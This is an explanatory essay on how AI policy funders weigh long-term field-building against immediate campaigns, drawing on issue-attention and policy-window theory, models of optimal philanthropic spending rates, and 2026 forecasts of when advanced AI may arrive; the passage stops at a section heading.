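# Planning more than ten years ahead in AI policy during a boom in funding and attention

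## The choice between long plans and present opportunities

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments and companies should do about artificial intelligence, and getting them to do it through laws, technical standards, agencies and treaties. Charitable foundations fund some of this work, and they repeatedly have to choose between long-term plans and immediate opportunities. For example, a foundation with money for one large project could fund a ten-year programme of doctoral scholarships and fellowships, hoping that the graduates will later staff ministries, regulators and university departments. Or it could fund a campaign on a bill that a legislature will vote on this year. Almost nobody would have completed the programme by the time of the vote.

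The *payoff time* of a piece of work is how long it takes to have an effect. The campaign would take some months, while the programme would take perhaps five years to produce its first graduates and perhaps fifteen before any of them runs an agency. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the planner intends a plan to take effect. A campaign with a short payoff time may serve a plan with a very long horizon, for instance if the bill would set up a regulator that its sponsors expect to last for decades.

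*Field-building* means creating the researchers, organisations, training and careers that a field needs; the doctoral programme is one example. *Absorptive capacity* is how much money a field can use well in a given year with the people and organisations it already has. A sudden rise in giving, such as the one in 2025 and 2026, does not raise absorptive capacity on its own, because people must be trained first.

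Many of these funders come to policy from *AI safety*, the research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. They tend to care most about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes civilisation sharply, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses a different threshold, *artificial general intelligence*, meaning a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition but spread through the economy too slowly to double the rate of technological progress, so it matters which threshold a forecaster has in mind.

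*AI timelines* are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, which are different from decisions about how far ahead to plan. Someone who expects transformative AI within eight years can still sensibly fund a twenty-year plan, because she doubts her own forecast or thinks the institutions will matter afterwards.

The case for the programme is that some of its steps cannot be hurried. Doubling a doctoral student's grant does not halve the time to a doctorate, and a new official needs years in government before anyone trusts her to draft a statute. A funder who waits until the need for such people is obvious will get them too late. The case for the bill is that it comes up this year and may not come up again, because its sponsor may lose her seat or the public may lose interest. If transformative AI arrives in six years, a programme that takes fifteen years to produce results will be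 too late for the event it was meant to address.

### Planning horizon and type of harm

This disagreement is easy to confuse with an older one, between people who worry about harms that AI does now and people who worry about what much more capable systems might do later. People have used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for both. In the typical definitions given by *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), near-term issues are fairly well understood, have concrete examples and relate to recent progress in machine learning, while long-term issues might arise far in the future from far more advanced systems. The report also counts lasting effects on international security, race relations and the distribution of power as long-term, though some of these could plainly follow from systems already in use. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the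 distinction captures people's actual priorities badly and breaks it into four separate dimensions.

How far ahead policymakers plan is a separate question from which harm they want to prevent. A government that wants to stop biased hiring software may need ten years to train enough auditors to examine it. Legislators who fear that a future model will help someone build a weapon may pass a reporting requirement for developers in a single session.

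The confusion affects the argument about resources. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2018) responded to the complaint that worries about superintelligence distract from real problems such as algorithmic bias. She considered media attention, funding and talent, and found much of a trade-off only in media attention. She saw funding as more like two growing pies with little overlap, since the donors who cared about advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on bias. That was a reasonable reading of 2018, but it doesn't help the foundation in the example, where a slow project and a fast one compete for the single budget of a donor worried about one kind of harm.

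### An early statement of the problem

In *AI timelines and strategies*, Sarah Constantin (2015) considered how the value of AI safety research depends on when "strong AI" arrives, a term she used more or less interchangeably with human-level AI. She had recently earned a doctorate in mathematics and was writing a guest post for AI Impacts, a project that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. Supposing that basic safety research takes ten to twenty years, she wrote that it is relatively pointless if strong AI is ten years away and a good idea if strong AI is around fifty years away, but can wait if strong AI is more than a century away.

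The arithmetic alone does not quite support that last verdict, because a twenty-year programme aimed at a date fifty years away could start thirty years from now and still finish in time. The conclusion still holds because, in the rest of the post, research is only the first step. Somebody then has to get the results into mainstream textbooks, students have to learn from them, and some of those students have to grow up to build the systems. Constantin's example was the computer science undergraduates of 2050. Her verdict on the ten-year case also seems too harsh, since research programmes produce some of their benefits before they end, and an unfinished one may have trained useful people by its fourth or fifth year.

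Her second consideration was that AI funding had risen and fallen since the 1960s, with roughly fifteen years between peaks. Each boom had centred on a handful of techniques that eventually ran into limits, and people and institutions were lost between booms. Nobody in 2015 looked to the expert-systems companies of the 1980s for guidance on AI, and she saw no reason to expect the leading firms of 2015 to fare better. If strong AI was many decades off, it would probably come from an institution that did not exist yet, under decision-makers who were young or unborn. "Institutional cultures are rarely built to last decades," she wrote. Winning over the current leaders was therefore not particularly important. She recommended basic research, teaching, and new institutions that could keep the concern alive through a period when AI looked like a fad.

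She also acknowledged how hard this is. She asked her readers to imagine someone in 1965 trying to influence the AI of 2015, and suspected that laws or corporate policies secured in 1965 might have had no lasting effect. She left this as a historical question worth investigating.

All of this advice depends on a long timeline. Constantin assumed that strong AI in the 2020s was vanishingly unlikely, which she said was more conservative than most surveys of AI researchers. That premise looks much weaker in 2026, when forecasts run from a few years to several decades and the boom she expected to pass has grown. On a short timeline her recommendations roughly reverse, because today's companies and legislators will make the decisions and textbooks for 2050 are irrelevant. The post holds up better as a description of the choice than as a recommendation. She closed by contrasting plans for future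 decades with taking advantage of the current boom and "locally hill-climbing", a computer science term for always taking whichever next step leads upwards, without checking whether the route leads to the highest peak.

### Attention that fades: Downs

Political scientists have studied how long booms in attention to other subjects last. In the best-known account, *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American public interest in most major domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves.

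In what he called the pre-problem stage, some condition is already bad, often worse than it will be later, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". The public notices the problem and expects society to solve it fairly soon. People then slowly realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, including the benefits some of them get from things as they are. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, and the problem remains largely unsolved.

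Downs thought the problems likely to follow this pattern were those that hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no intrinsically exciting qualities, or have lost them. AI meets these criteria only in part. Powerful companies and a great many users benefit from it. But AI keeps producing events that are exciting to read about, and if a large part of the population lost their jobs to it, the harm would no longer fall on a minority. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than attention to smog did, but it would be rash to plan on that.

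Downs described the cycle without measuring it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tried to test it using United States federal government records. It coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had at least one clear peak. Environmental policy was the most extreme case, with 67 per cent of its events in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s. The peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

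Activity did not fall back to its starting level after the peak, however. Across five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, Peters and Hogwood found it on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. That average excludes housing, which peaked in the 1940s and, by their own counts, was about as active afterwards as before. They also concede that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what the agency does. Still, the general pattern agrees with Downs's own observation that the programmes and agencies a government founds at the height of public interest almost always outlast that interest. They do change form, though. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many new bodies, 76 per cent of the events of the 1940s were replacements of one organisation by another.

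Polling on the environment, Downs's own example, points the same way. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported on a review of ten years of opinion surveys. When pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems, few still mentioned pollution, but support for environmental protection had lasted.

If attention to AI follows anything like Downs's curve, the foundation with one project to fund should expect the doctoral programme to go through years when donors and ministers are focused on other issues, and whoever designs the programme should arrange its funding to last through them. But the curve also gives people who think in decades a reason to support the campaign, since governments create lasting institutions when attention is at its peak.

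### Proposals that wait: Kingdon

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied federal policymaking in Washington, gave the other standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it. Kingdon described policymaking as three processes, or "streams", that run largely independently, and rejected the view that officials identify a problem, have their staff work out the options and then choose the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often after a striking event. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups slowly develop possible solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood, which determine whether those in power have a motive to act.

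Major change becomes possible during what Kingdon called a *policy window*, a short period when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. This can happen because the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges, according to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners.

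The streams move at different speeds, and this difference matters most for the choice between slow and fast work. Attention can arrive in a week, but a proposal for major change usually takes far longer. Specialists must first criticise and revise it until it looks technically feasible, tolerably cheap, and acceptable to both the policy community and the public, a process Kingdon called softening. There is seldom time for this once the window has opened, so experienced advocates "lie in wait", in Kingdon's phrase, with solutions ready to attach to whatever problem comes along. Cairney and Zahariadis add, from the same theory, that attention to a problem may rise and hold only when policymakers know that a solution already exists, so preparation might also help to open the window.

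On this view, the doctoral programme and the campaign are earlier and later stages of the same process. The campaign needs people who can write a bill that survives lawyers, budget offices and lobbyists, and they mostly learnt how in quieter years. It therefore relies on field-building that somebody funded long ago, just as a later campaign that nobody can yet describe will rely on this year's scholarships.

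Bommasani and colleagues use the early history of internet security as a warning about missed opportunities. Specialists had been writing about weak computer security since at least 1976. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all machines on the internet within a day. The press covered it widely and a court convicted Morris, but policymakers went on responding to incidents one at a time, and the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely" and that one was open for AI in California in 2025. Their example supports long-term planning about as well as it supports acting quickly, because in their account no worked-out reform was ready in 1988, when the problem finally had public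 attention. It is unclear whether such a reform would have succeeded.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had made a similar argument about AI policy as a whole. The field was still new enough for people to choose how to frame its problems and which instruments to use, but they thought this flexibility would not last. Political moods might also shift over the coming years and decades and make progress much harder. They warned that both people worried about present systems and those worried about future ones could miss this opportunity.

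Kingdon's account only partly reconciles the two sides. Over twenty years, scholarships and campaigns support each other, but in any one year they draw on the same budget and often the same few experienced people, so a field with little absorptive capacity can lose its researchers to a campaign. Waiting with a proposal ready also makes sense only if another policy window will open in time, which is doubtful if timelines are short. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to include ways to revise the thresholds that determine which AI developers a law covers, because the technology changes so quickly. A bill drafted for one generation of models and then shelved would become outdated for the same reason, while trained people would probably stay useful for longer.

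The theory also doesn't predict when a window will open. Cairney and Zahariadis call it a flexible metaphor and ask whether researchers can define its elements well enough to establish cause and effect. Cairney (2017) complained that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The theory explains fairly well, after the fact, why a measure passed when it did, but a funder deciding how much to commit to this year's bill and how much to keep for a window that may open in 2031 or never needs another way to quantify the choice.

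## Calculating how fast to spend

A funder's *spending rate* is the share of its capital that it gives away each year. A funder that keeps its money earns returns on it and can spend it later, when it knows more about which projects work. Spending now on people and research can also compound, since trained researchers train others and early results save work for later researchers. Spending now is also more likely to take effect in time if transformative AI comes soon. Several researchers have modelled this trade-off, and the best spending rate in their models ranges from zero to about 35 per cent of capital a year. A few assumptions account for most of that range.

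### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for a low rate is *patient philanthropy*, the idea that a donor should invest the money and give it away much later, perhaps after centuries. Its main proponent, the Oxford economist Philip Trammell, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that American shares had returned over 7 per cent a year for a century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred, and any reason for giving today has to outweigh that growth. Later donors will also know more. Nobody two hundred years ago could have paid for anti-malarial bed nets, because they did not exist. It would also be a coincidence if the present were the moment in history when money does the most good.

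Trammell illustrated the idea with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent of the price of owning a plot, so the right to the plot after that costs only about 10 per cent. Most buyers care little about what happens after a century, so someone who does care can buy those later years cheaply.

The argument depends on five premises. The donor must value future people's welfare about as much as present people's. Returns must outpace the cost of doing good, which rises as the world gets richer and others take the cheap opportunities. The money must survive wars, confiscation and trustees who drift from the founder's purpose. The best opportunities must not be concentrated in the present. Finally, most other funders must be less patient, which matters more than it first appears.

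Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, worked out why. He began with someone who spends alone, and whose best spending rate is

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

where r is the real return on investments, δ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra spending within a year loses its value. (At γ = 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good.) With a 5 per cent return and γ = 2, a funder who does not discount the future at all should spend 2.5 per cent of her capital a year, and one who discounts it at 5 per cent a year should spend 5 per cent. Greater patience lowers the rate smoothly.

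The result changes when two funders with different discount rates support the same cause. In the simplest equilibrium, the patient funder spends nothing until the impatient one has run out of money, however small the difference between their discount rates. He thinks she is already overfunding the early years, so his money would do more good later. She spends even faster than she otherwise would because she knows he will cover the later years. If they have equal budgets and discount the future at 1 and 5 per cent, with γ = 1, then by Trammell's formulas the patient funder waits about 24 years. The game has other equilibria, including some in which the two coordinate and both do better.

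One objection to investing now and giving later is that recipients could earn the returns themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people today, and recipients who put it in an index fund earning 7 per cent. If recipients can do this, the donor needs a reason to wait and invest for them. The objection is weaker in AI policy, where the beneficiaries are the general public and nobody could hand them the money to invest.

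AI creates a more serious difficulty for the patient funder, because if she expects transformative AI to make her money worthless in ten years, she can't count on a century of compounding. In the formula, a yearly chance of that happening has the same effect as impatience. If a funder who does not otherwise discount the future puts the chance at 10 per cent a year, her best spending rate in the example above rises from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent.

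But AI might also be the moment a patient funder is waiting for. When Wiblin and his colleagues asked Trammell in early 2020 whether COVID-19 was such a moment, he thought it unlikely, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were happy to spend on it. He would rather wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, and transformative AI could easily be one. The funder then wants to be as useful as possible when transformative AI arrives, which might mean still having the money or having spent it on people years before.

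### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the most detailed model of that choice. They imagined one funder controlling all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where it does the most good. The funder wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "goes successfully". Users of the model can define success, for example as AGI not causing an existential catastrophe.

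The funder has three stocks. Money, M, grows with returns and shrinks with spending on research, a, and on influence, b. Research, R, covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe systems. Influence, I, is the degree of control that the funder's side has over how developers build AGI, whether through personal connections or through legislation. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the yearly changes are:

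M′ = rM − a − b

R′ = a⁰·³ − 0.03R

I′ = b⁰·² × I⁰·³ × c − 0.25I

The small exponents on a and b mean that returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget yields only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget yields 1.15 times as much new influence. Research goes out of date slowly, at 3 per cent a year. Influence halves in about 2.8 years without new spending, though existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c stands for competition from others who want to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2 per cent as much.

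The program combines research and influence into a single number for "preparedness", and one can partly substitute for the other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The user also enters a probability distribution for the year AGI arrives. For each year, the program multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success given how prepared the funder would be. It reduces the product by 2 per cent for every year of waiting, to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. It then searches numerically for the spending schedule with the highest total, though it isn't guaranteed to find it.

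The model also has an optional "fire alarm", a short period when the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. The main results do not include it.

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, varying the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and the difficulty of making it go well. The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

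| Chance of success had AGI arrived in 2022 | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

"The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent under some views. It estimated that the actual rate in 2022 was at most 3 per cent.

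The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because the curve is S-shaped. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, a little preparation now achieves almost nothing, so the funder saves until she can afford enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is near, she has no time to save, so she spends quickly. The size of the fund matters for the same reason. With ten times as much money, she can aim for the steep part without saving first, and the best rate is much higher.

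The gains from getting the spending rate right vary just as widely. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by a relative 39 per cent in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by under 2 per cent in the hard case with AGI around 2050. This seems to be a reason to favour faster spending. To be sure, we would also need to know how much a funder loses by spending 30 per cent a year and then finding that AGI is decades off.

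The headline rates also look more drastic than they are, because Cook assumed that the movement's capital was growing by 20 per cent a year and that growth would slow to 8.5 per cent over the following decade. A fund that grows by 20 per cent and spends 12 per cent still gets bigger. Cook and Corlouer found that their best schedule was usually only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending each year's growth and keeping the capital constant. With slower growth, the best rate was lower but still above what the movement was spending.

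#### Doubts about the inputs

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". Some of the inputs matter a good deal for AI policy. If influence fades fast and research can't replace it, the funder should spend heavily now even when she expects AGI around 2050, presumably because her influence won't last that long and she has the best chance of making a difference if AGI comes early. A half-life of 2.8 years may be about right for influence through personal connections at an AI company, but it seems too short for a statute or a regulator, given Downs's observation that agencies usually outlast the public interest that created them. A funder who thinks her policy work will last should enter a much slower rate of decay and expect a different spending schedule. The model also can't account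 for laws that delay AGI, because the arrival date in the model does not depend on what the funder does.

Another doubt is whether a field can absorb the money. The equations assume that every extra dollar does some good, however much the funder has already spent that year. In practice a field can run out of projects worth funding, and grants beyond that point may do harm, for instance by giving the field a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders lacked good large projects and the staff to vet them, and that they could increase the supply by starting new projects. But their model holds the returns to spending constant over time, so it cannot show a funder building capacity for a few years and then spending faster.

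Trammell reviewed the model soon after it appeared. He thought the approach was largely right for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. But he thought a funder with only part of the budget was in a game, because they have to consider how other funders and AI companies will respond, and that this was why his own work had reached different conclusions. Cook replied that AI safety funders shared a goal closely enough for treating them as a single funder to work reasonably well.

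Trammell also found a mistake that he thought serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. The value of spending after the fire alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the units in which the user enters money. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, and the lower exponent is supposed to make late money less useful. If a user counts in millions, she enters $100 million as 100, which makes early money worth 100⁰·³, or about 4, and late money worth 100⁰·⁰⁵, or about 1.3. If she counts in billions, she enters the same sum as 0.1, and late money is worth more, because 0.1⁰·³ is about 0.5 and 0.1⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.9.

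Cook answered that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, and that he had counted in millions, so the effect did not reverse. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods with a separate multiplier for late spending, which would fix the problem. His reply answers the objection for the nine cases in the table, but the finding that a short alarm would raise the chance of success by 36 per cent and a longer one by 56 per cent is still in doubt, because the ratio between early and late spending is arbitrary even when its direction is right. Counting in thousands of dollars would have made early money about eighteen times as valuable.

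#### Allowing for uncertainty

A month after publication, Cook added a check that replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges. He repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and looked for simple rules that did well across all the draws. The best rule with a single fixed rate was to spend 4 to 6 per cent of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. Cook warned that he had used few samples. The check also allowed for spending after an alarm, which he thought lowered the recommended rates. It used the same returns before and after the alarm, so it avoids the mistake about units.

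These figures deserve more weight than the 35 per cent in the corner of the table, which applies only to a funder confident both that AGI is close and that the problem is hard. They also support the lower end of the headline claim.

A second model in the same paper is closer to the choice between field-building and campaigns. In it, the funder's side has a stock of resources that grow, such as skills, people and trust. It can use these up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as calling in favours from policymakers. If there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050, it should use up no more than about 3 per cent of the stock a year at first. If there is a 50 per cent chance by 2030, it should use 5 to 10 per cent. These rates are low largely because Cook guessed that the stock was growing by 40 per cent a year, and partly because the distribution of arrival dates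 puts almost no chance on AGI in the first few years.

#### What has changed since 2022

Cook put the money committed to AI safety at about $4 billion, calculated as 15 per cent of the $32.3 billion he attributed to donors in the movement. More than half of that $32.3 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished within weeks when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Funding has since recovered and grown. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* puts donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, or 40 per cent of Cook's $4 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the S-shaped curve is roughly right, having a larger fund is a reason to spend a larger share of it.

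The "2030" column also assumes that the funder has eight years left. In late 2026, it therefore fits a funder who sees an even chance of AGI by about 2034. A funder who still expects AGI around 2030 has half the time the column assumes.

### A lower estimate, and why it differs

Michael Dickens, a donor who has written several models of when to give, got much lower rates from an earlier model of spending on AI safety research. With even odds of AGI by 2050, the best rate peaked at about 3 per cent a year. With even odds of AGI within ten years, it was 5 per cent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. With even odds of AGI within a century, it was zero for the first fifty years.

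Part of the difference comes from how Dickens expressed his numbers. He let his funder decide once a decade and divided the result by ten, so 5 per cent a year means spending half the capital in ten years. Even so, Cook and Corlouer's funder with a similar forecast spends at least 25 per cent a year.

The most important assumption seems to be what money is worth after AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives the arrival can spend what is left on other good things, so money she doesn't need for safety research is never wasted. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. Dickens did the same in a draft, where the best schedule spent a much larger share of the capital each decade, and in some conditions all of it.

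The two models also differ in how fast money can become research. Dickens assumed that a funder can turn any amount of money into research at once, so waiting until the need is clear costs nothing extra. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, doubling the research done in one year takes ten times as much money, so a funder who wants a lot of research has to spread the work over many years and therefore start early. Dickens's model also doesn't include anything like influence, which fades and gets more expensive.

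Cook and Corlouer are closer to the truth about haste in AI policy, because money can't produce experienced officials quickly. The value of money left over when AGI arrives depends on the funder. A foundation that also works on global health could use it if the world still has problems that money can solve, but one that works only on AI safety would have no further use for it.

### A schedule worked by hand

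Dickens later returned to the question for his own giving. He had put a lot of the money he made at a technology start-up into a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity, and wanted to know how much of it to donate each year. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) uses a rule simple enough to work out on paper. His threshold is "the singularity", after which he assumes that his money no longer matters. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects, later gifts benefit from better information, and he is unsure which matters more.

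Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. A donor who knew it would come in five years would give 20 per cent of her starting capital a year, and one who knew it would come in ten would give 10 per cent. A donor who doesn't know which puts half her money into each plan. She gives 15 per cent of her starting capital a year for five years and, if the singularity hasn't come, 5 per cent a year for the next five.

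Adding a twenty-year case, with a third of the weight on each date, gives the following schedule, again in shares of the starting capital:

| Years | Five-year plan | Ten-year plan | Twenty-year plan | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| 6 to 10 | none | 3.3% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 11 to 20 | none | none | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Adding a distant date for the singularity lowers the early rate of spending only slightly. The donor still gives away 58 per cent of her money in the first five years. If the singularity comes at the end of the fifth year, she can no longer use the remaining 42 per cent, which she had kept in case it came later.

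These percentages are shares of the original sum, so they are not directly comparable with Cook and Corlouer's, which are shares of the capital the funder has at the time. By the fifth year the donor in the table has 53 per cent of her money left, so giving 11.7 per cent of the original sum takes 22 per cent of what remains.

Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, because every year without a singularity is evidence about its date. After five years, the donor in the table would know that the five-year forecast was wrong and would put even odds on the singularity being five or fifteen years away. Under the same rule, she would then spend about 5.6 per cent of her original capital a year, slightly more than the 5 per cent in the table.

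For his own plan, Dickens used a continuous range of dates with a median of seven years, which meant spending about 20 per cent of his starting money in the first year and less in each year after. His earlier model gave only 5 per cent, although its forecast was not very different. This is further evidence that the result depends mainly on the value of leftover money, which the newer rule sets at zero.

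#### What the example leaves out

The rule ignores investment returns. If capital earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and the donor pays out each plan in equal instalments, the three totals in the table rise to about 14.7, 7.0 and 2.7 per cent of the starting capital. Returns add most to the later gifts, but the schedule keeps the same shape.

Much higher returns could change the spending schedule. When a reader suggested to Dickens that funds betting on AI might earn 50 to 100 per cent a year, he replied that a few very good years are poor evidence about the next few, and that he generally assumed 5 per cent. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue instead that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should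 expect to multiply her money by something like 10 to 100. They don't treat AGI as a deadline for spending. They think donors should spend most philanthropic money during the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. AI systems could then replace scarce human staff, so organisations could grow without finding people to hire. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

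Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, disagreed a few weeks later. Its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5 per cent of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues that 30 to 50 per cent is closer to right. Its main reason is the effect of other donors' giving, which Dickens's rule also leaves out. Many future donors hold their wealth in AI companies and can't yet sell it. In Manifund's illustration, a billion dollars given now might be half of the year's giving. If AI investments grow tenfold, the donor will have ten billion dollars, but everyone else's holdings will have grown too, and her gift will be about 1 per cent of the trillion dollars given each year.

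This reverses Trammell's reasoning. His patient funder waits because others are spending too early, whereas here others will spend late, so the funding gap is now. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about giving sooner. The illustration assumes that a gift matters in proportion to its share of total funding. That seems reasonable if the number of good projects stays about the same, but less so if MacAskill is right that AI labour will create room for far more of them.

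MacAskill is unsure of his argument because scaling up philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which AI labour could not speed up. Manifund thinks it does, because both organisations and their grantmakers need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. That seems more likely to be right for AI policy, since ministries and legislatures will work at a human pace for as long as humans run them. But the dispute is also partly about values. In a comment under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, one reader pointed out that MacAskill sees enormous differences in how good the future could be even if humanity survives. Someone who cares most about which of those futures we get has more reason to save money for the period when that is decided than someone whose first priority is preventing a catastrophe.

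The rule also ignores how long a grant takes to have an effect. In the table, a grant made in the last month before the singularity counts for as much as one made in the first year. If the work takes three years to have any effect, the donor has two, seven or seventeen useful years rather than five, ten or twenty. By the same calculation, she would then give 23 per cent of her starting capital a year for two years, about 7 per cent a year for the next five and 2 per cent a year for the last ten. A programme that takes fifteen years to put its graduates in charge of agencies would achieve nothing in the five-year and ten-year cases, and would have its full benefit in the twenty-year case only if the donor started it within the first five years.

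## Deciding which arrival dates for advanced AI to plan for

All of these spending schedules start from a forecast, and the forecasts that people published in 2026 are decades apart.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean, roughly, a system so capable that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

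Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data on its own models and found that progress had sped up only slightly on a similar measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were a step in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

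The group's dates have also moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group felt somewhat more confident in its forecasts, partly because three methods of extrapolation had given similar answers. Less than three months later, it interpreted METR's report as showing an acceleration that its model had given a less than 4 per cent chance. Its November dates may well move again, in either direction.

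The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later forecast from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding. The AI must be on sale, so a secret system inside one company would not count, however capable it was. It must also cost at most five times as much as human labour and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

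The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported on an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their answers implied an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year difference. The answers date from December 2024, and the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies.

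Recent experience counts somewhat against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But underestimating progress on benchmarks over 18 months doesn't tell us how wrong someone is about 2050.

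### The case for planning for an early date

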